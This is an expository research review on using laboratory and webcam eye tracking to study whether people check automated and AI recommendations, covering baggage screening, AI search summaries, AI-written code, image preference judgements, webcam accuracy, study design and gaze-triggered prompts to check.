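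Eye tracking could show why screeners missed the knives. They may have stopped searching after checking the frame, as people sometimes do in laboratory tasks like the one in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. Response times didn't differ significantly between the groups, so any time screeners spent on a wrong frame may have left them less time to search for the knife. Or they may have looked at the knife as usual but failed to recognize it. McCarley and colleagues' method would separate these explanations. If miscues cut the search short, screeners should fixate fewer knives, and if miscues impair recognition, screeners should find fewer of the knives they fixate. Huegli and colleagues propose eye tracking for this purpose.

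CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) recommends telling screeners to inspect the entire image after an alarm. This should help if they are stopping too soon, but may do little if they can't recognize the knife. Huegli and colleagues prefer to send every framed bag for a second search, as Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) had also suggested in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*. The screener would then not need to judge the frame and could spend the whole time looking for other threats. However, this would mean more hand searches, since the software that airports use for this wrongly frames between 6% and 20% of bags.

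### Alarms without a location, and bags nobody sees

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of a bag people search when an automated aid doesn't show where a threat might be. They recorded mouse movements instead of gaze. Forty-five novices saw each bag for a fifth of a second, then had to move a small window over it with the mouse to see more. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a threat.

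When a bag contained no threat, participants ended their search earlier and uncovered less of the bag with the aid than without it. The effect was small on average, but one participant never searched a harmless bag when the aid was available. The aid also slightly reduced participants' accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%, mainly because it raised many false alarms.

The mouse window has an advantage over an eye tracker, because participants couldn't have examined the parts they left covered, except in the first brief glimpse. But moving a window takes more effort than moving the eyes, so people may stop searching sooner than they would at a real checkpoint. The aid missed only two threats per participant, too few to show whether the shorter searches led people to overlook them.

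If the software hides the bags it clears, the screener has no chance to catch its misses. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this arrangement with 18 students in a simulated subway checkpoint, again without recording gaze. Students whose system was right 70% of the time found it unacceptable and said they felt compelled to check every bag marked "safe". Those whose system was right 90% of the time were willing to let it hide the bags it marked safe, although it would still have hidden about one in ten of the bags with a threat. Each level of reliability had only six students, so these results are tentative.

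Hiding cleared bags helps search in one clear way, by making threats less rare among the bags people see. In the example with 1,000 bags, about 10% of the images that reach a screener would contain a bomb, instead of 1%. But in Huegli and colleagues' experiment, the software framed only 75% of the bombs, while screeners found 90% to 93%. Even if they accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the software missed. They couldn't have found any of those bombs if they had seen only the framed bags.

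## How people read AI-generated answers, code and cited sources

A baggage screener can check a red frame by looking inside it, because the software draws the frame on the X-ray image. When an AI system answers a question in writing, the evidence is often on another page. Suppose a chatbot tells a visitor that a museum is open until 9 p.m. on Fridays and links to the museum's website, which lists the late opening on Thursdays. The chatbot's sentence is the recommendation and the opening hours on the website are the raw data, so rereading the sentence would not help the visitor find the mistake.

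Some answers include apparent evidence in the same paragraph, such as a quotation from the website. The AI system generated that quotation too and may have got it wrong, so it is still part of the recommendation until someone compares it with the page. To tell which claim a person read, researchers also need a separate area of interest for each sentence or even each word, and at that scale tracker drift can easily put a recorded fixation on the wrong line.

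### Measures of reading

*First-pass time* is how long a reader spends on a passage between first landing on it and first leaving it. *Total reading time* also includes every later visit. It is among the measures described in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which presents a collection of eye movements recorded while people read chatbot responses. The difference between the two is the rereading time:

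$$\text{rereading time} = \text{total reading time} - \text{first-pass time}$$

If the visitor reads the museum sentence for 2.5 seconds, moves on, and later comes back to it for one second, the first-pass time is 2.5 seconds and the rereading time is one second. The jump back to earlier text is called a regression.

| Measure | What can cause it | Evidence of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Long first-pass time | Difficult words, interest or doubt | Weak |
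| Regressions and rereading | Doubt, confusion or a lost place | Weak, unless the reader has just come from the source |
| Skipped lines | Skimming or running out of time | Strong evidence that the reader didn't check the claims in them |
| Looks at a citation | Curiosity about where the claim came from | Shows at most that the reader considered who the source was |
| Looks at the relevant passage in the source | Comparing it with the claim | Strongest, especially if the reader then returns to the answer |

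Readers can catch some mistakes just by rereading an answer, such as figures that don't add up, but they can't catch a wrong opening day this way if the sentence otherwise makes sense.

Slow reading is also an unreliable sign that a reader is suspicious. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people made longer fixations on AI-generated text than on human-written text, perhaps because it was harder to process. It also describes a study in which readers were close to chance at telling which news articles an AI had written, yet programs could predict which ones were AI-written from the readers' gaze and bodily responses. People may therefore read AI text differently without suspecting anything.

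### Gaze on AI summaries in search results

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results and link to the pages they cite. They reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people as they used copies of Google results pages with an AI summary at the top. Each person did ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. They could open the ordinary results and take as long as they liked.

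| Average per results page | AI summary | Ten ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation time | 27.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Fixation time per word | 170 ms | 34 ms |

The summary received 59% of the fixation time on the page, although the ordinary results had 2.8 times as many words. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, each word takes 250 milliseconds, so people probably skimmed the summaries or read only part of them.

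People may have spent much of the 14.8 seconds on the ordinary results checking the summary, or almost none of it. Of the 33 people who commented on whether they trusted the summaries, eight mentioned the need to check them, and one described using the ordinary results to confirm what the summary said. But people may also have looked at the results because the summary didn't answer their question. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which claim a person had just read and whether the result they looked at next was relevant to it.

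The experiment can't show how people use citations, because the researchers removed the links from the summaries to avoid technical problems with the eye tracking. Because of this change, four participants gave the lack of sources as a reason for distrusting the summaries. The researchers also didn't plant any errors, so they couldn't test whether people who looked at more of the results caught more mistakes. The fact-checking experiment with 54 people did include wrong advice, but it showed the evidence alongside each claim, so nobody had to follow a link to find it.

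### Looking at a citation and opening it

If the visitor sees that the link leads to the museum's own website, she may decide that this is good enough. She has checked who the source is, but not whether it supports the claim. An eye tracker could record her look at the link, while a click log would record nothing unless she opened the page.

People often look at parts of a search results page without clicking on them. In *AllSERP*, Edmonds (2026) analyzed gaze and clicks from 2,776 Google searches. People fixated on 44% of the "People also ask" boxes, which list related questions, but clicked on them only twice in total. This gap suggests that a low click rate on citations wouldn't prove that people ignore them, although these boxes aren't citations.

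People rarely click on the sources cited in AI search summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

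The 1% figure leaves out some ways of checking. The researchers counted only the first three cited links and only the next page a person visited, so they would have missed someone who read an ordinary result first and then went back to a citation. They collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, by which time some of the summaries may have changed. Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025).

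An industry study from May 2025 seems to give much higher figures. In Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, 7.4% of desktop users and 19% of mobile users clicked on a citation. But these are shares of people, and each person did eight tasks, according to PPC Land's *Most users only read top third of Google AI Overviews* (2025). If every task showed a summary and a person was equally likely to click each time, the chance of a click per summary would be

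$$1-(1-0.074)^{1/8} \approx 1\%$$

on a desktop computer and about 2.6% on a phone. The desktop figure therefore agrees with Pew's, although the study had only 70 participants. Its median scroll depth was 30% of the summary, so many people probably never reached the claims lower down, let alone the sources for them.

### What opening the sources could reveal

About one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacks support from the pages they cite. The figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, who ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. An AI model split the summaries into individual claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages:

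| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% after rounding. These claims may still be true, since they may have come from a page that the summary didn't cite. A supported claim can also be false if its source is wrong.

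A reader who opens the right page can see at once that it contradicts the summary. Claims that no cited page mentions are more common than contradictions and take more work to find. The summaries cited a median of eight pages, and a reader would have to search all of them to be sure that a claim was missing. If an eye-tracking study counted any visit to a source as a check, it would count a claim as checked even when the reader opened one page, didn't find the claim and gave up.

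The 11% figure could be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites, which may have supported some of the claims. They calculate that the rate would fall to 5.3% if those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the summaries that cited them. That estimate is too low, because a claim that one source supports and another contradicts would still be in dispute by their own definitions. Keeping those claims in the count gives a rate of about 6.7%.

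Some cited pages, such as weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the researchers read them, so the AI model wrongly marked some claims as unsupported. But when two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, they found two mistakes, and both overstated how well the source supported the claim.

Even if all the contradictions are real, a reader would have to check 38 claims on average to find one. Opening a source is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from acting on a wrong claim would be at least 38 times the effort of checking, assuming that the check always succeeds. A one-minute check of the website is worthwhile for the museum visitor if a mistake would waste a two-hour trip, but someone who is only curious about the opening hours has little reason to check. A click rate of 1% could therefore include many sensible decisions not to check, but click logs don't show what people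 did with the answers.

About half of the searches were about sports, so the share of supported claims may also be different for more important questions, such as those about health. The model found support for 94.8% of health claims, but that figure is based on only 74 summaries.

### Programmers reviewing AI-written code

Programmers can check AI-written code by comparing it with a description of what the program should do, or by running it. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recorded the gaze and actions of 28 participants, mostly students, as they repaired three Java programs. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written parts of each program in response to requests chosen because they led it to make mistakes. The researchers told half of the participants that the code came from Copilot.

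The requests to Copilot appeared as comments in the code. Participants often switched between the code and these comments, and some said in interviews that they were comparing Copilot's code with the request. This is a form of cross-checking, but the comments didn't contain everything participants needed to know. For example, one comment asked for code to create a lion from its name alone. Copilot's version gave the lion feathers and the wrong default conservation status. The feathers were obviously wrong, but the correct status was in a separate instruction document, so participants couldn't find that mistake by comparing the code with the comment.

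| Average | Told about Copilot | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Total fixation time | 254 s | 207 s |
| Time reading the instructions | 49 s | 67 s |

Participants who knew that Copilot had written the code looked at it for longer and fixed more bugs. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 didn't realize that an AI had written it. The difference between the groups doesn't show that looking longer led to more repairs, because the participants who knew also used Copilot more often while they worked.

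In a more direct test, the ratio of time on code to time on comments correlated only weakly with fixing bugs (0.10). It accounted for about 1% of the variation, and the result was not significant at the usual threshold. The ratio may also be mislabeled. As labeled, the figures mean that people spent roughly four to six times as long on the comments as on the code, and that those who knew about Copilot gave relatively more time to the code. Tang and colleagues conclude instead that knowing about Copilot made people focus more on the comments. Both the figures and this conclusion would make sense if the ratio were actually time on comments to time on code.

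Gaze data can also miss one of the best ways to check code, which is to run it. Participants ran their program to look at its output about 7.5 times per task. Someone who runs a calculator program and presses every button can find a broken button without reading the code. An eye tracker would record looks at the calculator, but a count of looks at code and comments would leave out this check. The researchers avoided this problem by also logging what participants did in the programming software.

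In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), programmers made fewer fixations and spent less time on code when they worked with Copilot than when they worked with a human partner. They may have trusted Copilot, or they may have looked longer at a human partner's code because the partner typed it gradually. Participants in the 2024 study also had a reason to look closely, because their task was to find and repair mistakes. Both experiments used early versions of Copilot. Each piece of generated code in the 2024 study was only tens of lines long, so the results may not hold for programmers who review much larger changes.

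### Choosing between AI-generated images

Developers train some AI systems on people's choices between two outputs. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gaze could predict these choices. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, each pair with its text prompt. For each pair, they chose the image they preferred and rated their confidence.

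People looked about equally at the images until roughly the last second, when their gaze shifted towards the one they chose. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. A program used measures such as looking time and revisits to predict the choices of people outside its training data with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the location of the last fixation gave 76% accuracy, but by then people have probably already decided and are looking at the image they are about to choose.

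People switched between the images more often when they were unsure, at 0.38 times a second when confidence was low and 0.31 when it was high. The number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer.

These choices had no right answer, so predicting a preference is different from measuring verification. Suppose the museum visitor sees two chatbot answers, one saying the museum opens late on Thursday and the other saying Friday. If she prefers the Friday answer because it suits her plans, her gaze may drift towards it just before she chooses it. A program could then predict her choice correctly even if the answer is wrong. Looking back and forth between the answers may show her that they disagree, which could prompt her to check. But neither answer is raw data she can check the other against,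 so she still has to open the website to find out which is right.

In the image experiment, the text prompt was the closest thing to raw data, because people could check an image against it for anything missing. The researchers included looks from image to prompt among their 23 gaze measures, but they didn't deliberately add any mismatches. If some images left out an object named in the prompt, researchers could test whether people who looked back at the prompt were more likely to notice.

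## Can webcams replace laboratory eye trackers?

Cases of people accepting incorrect AI advice are rare, even when researchers plant errors. The 54 people in Sun and colleagues' fact-checking experiment gave about 39 wrong answers after incorrect advice, too few for a good test of whether gaze predicts them. At the same rate, 500 people would have given about 360. Recording that many people one at a time in a laboratory could take months, but most laptops have a webcam that can record people remotely. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026) recorded 606 people on their own computers in 36 hours of data collection.

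AI agents can now complete online surveys by themselves. *Webcam Eye-Tracking Compendium*, a guide for researchers, proposes using webcam gaze as a sign that a person is present, though that person could still be copying answers from a chatbot.

### How a webcam estimates gaze

A webcam has no infrared lamp, so the software has no steady reflection on the cornea to help it tell a turn of the eye from a shift of the head. Instead, it finds the eyes in the image and learns how their appearance changes with the place the person is looking at. WebGazer, a free program from 2016, is still the most widely used. According to Geller, Veríssimo and Droulin, in *Improving Webcam Eye-Tracking*, it uses a method called ridge regression. The program describes each calibration image of the eyes by a list of numbers $x_i$ and pairs it with the screen position $y_i$ where the person was clicking or looking.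 It then finds the weights *w* that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

once for horizontal and once for vertical positions. The first term is the error on the calibration points. The second penalizes large weights, so that the program doesn't fit the noise in a small set of images. The drawback is that the penalty tends to pull estimates towards the average calibration position, near the center of the screen.

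Newer programs use neural networks. Belopolsky and Perdreau tested one called Chiasm, which predicts gaze from a single image and then adjusts the prediction with a calibration. They founded the company that makes Chiasm, and the company paid for the study.

Both kinds of program depend on how the eyes looked during calibration. If the person leans back or the room gets darker, the image changes even though the gaze hasn't, and the estimate can shift. Frame rate also affects how well the software detects saccades. At 30 images a second, a saccade of 20 to 50 milliseconds may fall between two images or appear in only one or two, so the software has to infer it from the jump in position. It can miss short jumps because they look like jitter.

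### Errors of two to six centimeters

Belopolsky and Perdreau measured the error three times in each session:

| Average error | Chiasm (505 people) | WebGazer (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right after calibration | 2.4 cm | 4.5 cm |
| A second set of targets | 3.2 cm | 5.6 cm |
| After a three-minute game | 3.8 cm | 6.2 cm |

The paper's headline figure for Chiasm is the first one, about 2.3 degrees at a viewing distance of 60 centimeters. But that check used pulsating targets shown for 3.1 seconds. The later targets were still and lasted 1.5 seconds, so people may have looked at them less exactly. AI recommendations don't pulsate either, and people may take several minutes to work through a set, so 3.8 centimeters (3.6 degrees) is a safer figure for planning a study. It may somewhat overstate the error for quiet reading, because the game encouraged people to move their heads. A laboratory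 tracker's usual error is about half a degree.

Another program, the commercial platform Labvanced, had a reported average error of 1.4 degrees in its earlier validation, but an independent test was less encouraging. In *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026) recorded 42 readers with a webcam and a laboratory tracker at the same time. The webcam's horizontal errors averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 5.1 degrees. It was 3.3 degrees in a second experiment, which used a laptop and only two lines of text.

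### Panels and lines of text

Suppose a laptop screen is 35 centimeters wide, with a chatbot's answer on the left half and the source on the right. If the lines of text are half a centimeter apart, an error of 3.8 centimeters spans more than seven of them, so the recording can't show which line a person read. Whether it can show which panel they looked at depends on how far the look was from the border. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the share of looks that land in the wrong panel is:

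| Distance of the look from the border | Webcam (average error 3.8 cm) | Laboratory tracker (0.5 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 43% | 11% |
| 2 cm | 25% | Less than 0.1% |
| 4 cm | 9% | Less than 0.1% |
| 8 cm | 0.4% | Less than 0.1% |

Two large panels with a wide gap between them should therefore work for most people. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* compares laboratory and webcam recordings and also recommends using a few large regions, such as halves or quarters of the screen.

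The table is too simple in one respect, because webcam errors aren't purely random. Chiasm's estimates near the edges of the screen were shifted toward the center, and so toward the border between the panels in this layout. Much of the error was also a steady offset, since one person's recorded positions at a target scattered by only about 1.1 centimeters. If the software puts a person's look in the wrong panel, it will probably do the same with their next look at that spot, so recording more looks from that person won't help much.

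Webcams also miss looks that happened. Serrano-Carot and colleagues' first experiment used letters about two centimeters wide to allow for the webcam's error, but the webcam still showed readers skipping about 53% of the target words on first reading, compared with about 20% on the laboratory tracker. This undermines one of the best uses of gaze data, which is to show that someone didn't look at a detail they could only see by fixating it. In the earlier example of a faint spot, the tracker recorded a look from 98% of the people who took in the spot, so when it recorded no look, the chance that a person had taken in the spot fell from 50% to 3%. If a webcam recorded a look from only 60% of those people, and nothing else changed, the chance would fall only to 40%.

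Webcam data are more reliable when averaged over many people. Serrano-Carot and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with 66 people at home, whose webcams recorded about 26 images a second on average. They still found that people look longer at rare words than at common ones. Researchers may therefore be able to use webcams to show that one screen design leads to more checking than another, even if they can't tell whether a particular person checked a particular claim.

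### Recordings from AI job interviews

*What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (Lau and Kasneci, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of webcam-based or crowdsourced eye tracking. Gaze estimates were typically off by 3 to 4.5 degrees, at 12 to 30 images a second. The webcam studies usually reproduced known laboratory effects, but at only 40% to 60% of their size and with delays of 200 to 700 milliseconds. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so a webcam study would need roughly three to six times as many people as a laboratory study. Matching a laboratory study of 54 people would take about 150 to 340, which is realistic online.

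Lau and Kasneci also analyzed webcam recordings from *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), an experiment in which an AI avatar interviewed people for a job. Of 228 people recruited, 205 provided usable data, a loss of 10%. The platform, RealEye, removed anyone who failed the calibration check twice, so the true loss is higher if the 228 doesn't include those people. Geller and colleagues cite an average loss of about 13% across webcam studies. At that rate, a researcher who wants 500 usable recordings would need to recruit about 575 people.

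RealEye gives each recording a quality grade from 1 to 6. Grades were higher for people with more fixations, shorter sessions, wider browser windows or a Mac, while age made no significant difference. Lau and Kasneci interpret more fixations as a sign of engagement and long sessions as a sign of fatigue and unstable calibration. They estimate that an average participant has a 50% chance of a low grade once a session lasts 137 seconds.

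A simpler explanation may be that recordings with too few fixations for their length get low grades, probably because the software missed some fixations. In the model, each extra second lowers the odds of a better grade by 6.5%, and each extra fixation raises them by 2.5%. The two effects cancel out at 2.7 fixations a second, close to the normal rate of about three. The 137-second figure assumes that every session has the average number of fixations, however long it lasts, so it isn't good evidence that sessions have to be short.

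A bigger problem for studies of checking is that RealEye's grade doesn't measure how far the estimated gaze is from the true position. RealEye calculates the grade from the sampling rate, gaps in the data, the share of gaze on the screen and whether the software could detect fixations. A recording could therefore get a top grade even if the software recorded every look at the source as a look at the chatbot's answer.

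### Webcam studies of AI advice

The job interviews gave participants no advice to check, and very few researchers have used webcams to study how people rely on AI recommendations. The best example is the study in which dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI support. Chanda and colleagues recorded one group by webcam and a second, smaller group with a head-worn tracker. When the AI system gave a diagnosis without an explanation, the results were:

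| | Webcam | Head-worn tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 51 | 25 |
| Readings in the fixation analysis | 353 | 400 |
| Fixations per lesion when they agreed with the AI | 8.2 | 19.4 |
| Fixations per lesion when they disagreed | 13.4 | 24.9 |

The webcam group and the head-worn tracker group both made about five more fixations when they disagreed with the AI system. This was a 63% increase by webcam but only 28% by head-worn tracker, because the webcam recorded far fewer fixations overall. Comparisons between webcam and laboratory results therefore depend heavily on whether researchers use absolute or relative differences. The groups also contained different people in different surroundings, so the tracker may not explain the whole gap.

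The webcam group was about twice as large as the group that wore eye trackers but contributed less gaze data. At 16 lesions each, its 51 dermatologists should have produced 816 readings. Chanda and colleagues analyzed fixations for 43% of that number, about as many readings as 22 people would produce. The 25 dermatologists who wore a tracker contributed all 400 of their readings.

*LLM-Supported Decisions* (Reed, 2026) describes a student pilot study in which people judged whether web addresses were safe, once with AI guidance and once without. Webcam recordings showed that they looked more at guidance-related content when they had the AI. The summary gives no figures, and looking at guidance more isn't evidence that people checked it.

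### Designing a webcam study of checking

A sound study would show the AI's recommendation in one panel and the raw data in the other, with a wide empty gap between them. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of autonomous vehicles* used a similar layout in a laboratory and online, with one image on each half of the screen. Each trial should have only one claim to check, so that a look at the raw data can only be about that claim. Half of the participants should see the recommendation on the left and half on the right, so that a general bias towards one side doesn't look like a preference for the recommendation.

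Researchers also need to measure each person's error repeatedly, because a calibration that is accurate at the start can become inaccurate within minutes. Between blocks of trials, they could ask participants to read a number at a known place in one panel. This would show how often the software assigns that person's looks to the wrong panel, which is more useful here than an average error in degrees.

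As with areas of interest, researchers should fix their exclusion rules before collecting data. Geller and colleagues' plan for a laboratory study of webcam quality is a good model. It excludes recordings with fewer than 15 samples a second or more than 30% of the gaze off the screen, as well as people with fewer than 40 usable trials out of 60. Published studies often lack such rules. Of the 23 studies in the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, only five had exclusion rules that another team could fully reproduce, and 13 reported no validation or drift check.

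Finally, some of the AI's recommendations have to be wrong. With hundreds of participants, each person needs to see only one or two planted errors, so the AI can seem as reliable as it would in ordinary use.

### Who drops out, and what the camera records

Strict exclusion rules improve the recordings but can bias the sample. Serrano-Carot and colleagues excluded people who needed glasses. Belopolsky and Perdreau included them, but after the game, participants with glasses had an average error of 5.0 centimeters, compared with 3.7 for everyone else. Errors were also larger for people whose eyes were less open. A group of senior physicians would probably include a higher proportion of people with glasses than the 8% in that study, and a strict limit on error could exclude many of the most experienced physicians.

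The evidence on lighting and cameras is mixed. Belopolsky and Perdreau found no reliable relation between facial brightness and tracking error, and external webcams did no better than built-in ones. But their data don't include people whose tracker never started. In earlier research cited by Geller and colleagues, people who failed calibration were more likely to report using built-in webcams and being in poor conditions, such as natural light. Poor lighting and cameras may therefore reduce the number of recordings more than the quality of the remaining ones.

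In research on reliance, losing participants is most worrying when those lost check differently from those who remain. People who sit still and follow the calibration instructions may also check more carefully. People who refuse to turn on a camera may distrust technology in general, including AI. Researchers can test for some of this bias by letting people who fail calibration do the task anyway and comparing how many planted errors each group accepts. Assigning people to conditions only after calibration also helps, because failures at that stage then can't make the conditions differ. People who agree to the camera may check more than usual because they know it is on.

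Webcam video recorded at home can show a participant's face, their room and anyone who walks past. Software that runs entirely in the browser can estimate gaze without sending the video anywhere. Lau and Kasneci told participants that "no video or audio recordings are stored, only gaze data are processed". This protects privacy, but researchers can't use the video later to find out why the gaze data look wrong or reanalyze it with a better program. Keeping the video requires specific consent and secure storage.

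### Showing information only on click or hover

Researchers can avoid the camera by hiding the raw data until the participant clicks on it or moves the mouse over it. The Berlin spacecraft experiments and the study of baggage searches with a mouse window used this method. It is cheap, needs no calibration and works just as well for people with glasses. It is also more accurate than any eye tracker at showing that someone didn't read the data, because they can't have read what they never uncovered.

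But hiding information changes how people look for it. They can no longer notice something in their peripheral vision and turn to it. Students in the dial experiment caught far fewer pointer crossings when they could see only one dial at a time. Going back to the source also takes a deliberate hand movement, so people may rely more on memory and make fewer cross-checks than they would with both panels in view.

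The extra effort can change whether checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a radiologist whose aid was wrong in 2% of cases, a check prevented an average loss of 1.6 and took effort equivalent to a loss of 1, so she was right to check. If hiding the X-ray behind a click raised that effort to 2, checking would no longer be worthwhile. A researcher who used that display would therefore underestimate how often she checks at work, where the X-ray is always visible.

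## Interfaces that use gaze to prompt checking

Most researchers analyze gaze recordings afterward, but an eye tracker delivers its data almost at once, so an interface can respond while the person is still deciding. If a radiologist is about to accept "probable nodule, right upper lobe" without having looked at the upper lobe, the system could outline that area, delay the acceptance or ask the radiologist to look again. Unlike requiring a click to see the X-ray, this adds effort only for people who seem not to have checked.

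### Detect, decide, prompt and withdraw

Such a system adds up the radiologist's dwells on the upper lobe from the moment the X-ray opens. A simple rule is to prompt her when she presses "accept" if her total is under one second and the tracker has lost less than a tenth of her data. The system then outlines the upper lobe and holds back the acceptance. It withdraws the prompt once her total reaches one second or she presses "accept" again.

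The software starts counting when the X-ray opens so that it doesn't prompt a radiologist who read the image before the recommendation appeared. The limit on lost data keeps the software from treating a gap in the recording as a failure to look. The second press lets the radiologist overrule the prompt if she has checked in some other way.

Cockpit systems usually prompt pilots without waiting for them to make a decision. A system described in the conference proceedings *International Conference on System-Integrated Intelligence* (2025) showed a visual alert if a pilot didn't fixate on a critical object within a set time. Only one pilot trainer evaluated it. A similar system described in *Enhancing Pilot Situational Awareness with Eye Tracking* (2026) produced false positives, and some users missed its subtle cues during stressful maneuvers. Flashing or audible cues would be harder to miss,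 but they would make false positives more annoying.

### Circles where radiologists had already looked

The oldest evidence comes from a system that sent radiologists back to places they had already examined, because they have usually looked at or near the tumors they miss. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) reports that radiologists' gaze stayed on missed tumors for an average of 2.44 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds on tumor-free areas, so a long look can show where a missed tumor might be.

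In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski used gaze to prompt radiologists to recheck images. Software circled each place where a radiologist had looked for more than a second, and the radiologist then looked again. Performance rose by 16% on a measure that combines tumors found with false reports. Radiologists also performed better with the circles than when they took a second look without them.

The improvement may have come from the circles rather than the gaze data. In a follow-up, the same team circled likely tumor locations without using gaze, and performance rose by 21%. Krupinski and colleagues think a circle helps by separating a faint tumor from the distracting anatomy around it. However, people detected tumors just outside the circle less well than those inside. In a hospital, nobody knows in advance where the tumors are, so deciding where to put the circles requires a method such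 as gaze tracking or an AI system.

Later gains were smaller. In *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, Donovan, Manning and Crawford showed 20 people their own eye movements on each chest X-ray before a second reading. Performance rose by 3.3% on average. First-level radiography students gained most, at 8.4%, but similar students who took a second look without feedback gained 5.3%, and each of these groups had only five people. The feedback made no difference to experts, and in the team's earlier study of wrist fractures, experts did worse after it.

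### Marking what people have not searched

A prompt to verify advice would usually point to evidence the person hasn't looked at, and the results for that kind of feedback are worse. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments in which 109 people searched for a faint target. In three of them, people could hold down a key to see which areas they had or hadn't looked at. In a compulsory version, a gray mask covered each area until they looked there. The mask made searches much slower but no more accurate.

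In the last two experiments, people answered, saw the ten of 24 areas they had viewed least, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose in the first but not in the second, which differed only in having more targets. Drew and Williams think the improvement was due to chance.

Their data also show that such a prompt could have improved detection only slightly. In the experiment that showed an improvement, the ten areas contained the target in only about 8% of the trials that had one. People found 46% of those targets, so finding the rest would have raised the overall detection rate by only about four percentage points. Most of the missed targets were in areas people had already looked at.

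Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, found that a small change in the display could turn a benefit into harm. Their participants looked for Waldo in crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures, most of which didn't contain him. Accuracy here is the share of Waldos found minus the share of false reports:

| Display | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
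|---|---|---|
| Gray areas that cleared when people looked at them | 50% | 64% |
| Areas that turned gray after people looked at them | 57% | 43% |
| Gray areas that cleared on a timer, with no eye tracker | 49% | 32% |

In a simpler search for letters, neither of the gaze-based displays helped. When areas turned gray after a look, people went back to them less often and gave up sooner. They seem to have treated gray areas as finished, although one glance at a crowd is often not enough to find Waldo. The radiologist's prompt could have the same effect, because she may assume she has looked long enough if the outline disappears after one second.

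### Cues for changes that people missed

Gaze-based cues have worked better when the system can identify what the person needs to see. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most of them in military training, directed drones to protect a convoy in a simulation. Each did one mission with cues and one without. If a student failed to notice a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, a warning message appeared or part of the display changed color or blinked. Students already looking at the relevant area saw no cue.

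Scores were significantly higher with the cues overall, but only students who did the mission without cues first showed a clear improvement. Students who started with the cues scored about the same in both missions. Practice can explain the difference between the groups. If the cues add *c* points and one mission's practice adds *l*, the first group scores *c* + *l* higher with the cues than without, and the second group scores *c* − *l* higher. The second group's difference was near zero, which suggests that the cues helped about as much as the practice did. Averaging the two differences cancels *l* and leaves *c*, so a simple practice effect can't account for the overall benefit. Jei and colleagues still recommend a study with separate groups.

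The eye tracker may not have been necessary. The messages contained useful information, and students might have done just as well if the messages had appeared every time, regardless of where they were looking. In interviews, 88% said they hadn't noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as an advantage because the cues annoyed nobody, but a prompt to verify advice has to be noticeable enough to make someone stop and compare.

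### Switching automated steering on and off

In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tested a stronger response than a cue, switching control of the steering between driver and car based on the driver's gaze. Thirty-one people drove a simulated car and changed a CD whenever they heard a long beep. In the backup version, automated steering took over when they looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. In the forced version, the car steered itself until the driver looked away for 1.5 seconds, then returned the steering to the driver.

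| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane center (median) | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane center (median) | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload, 0 to 100 (median) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

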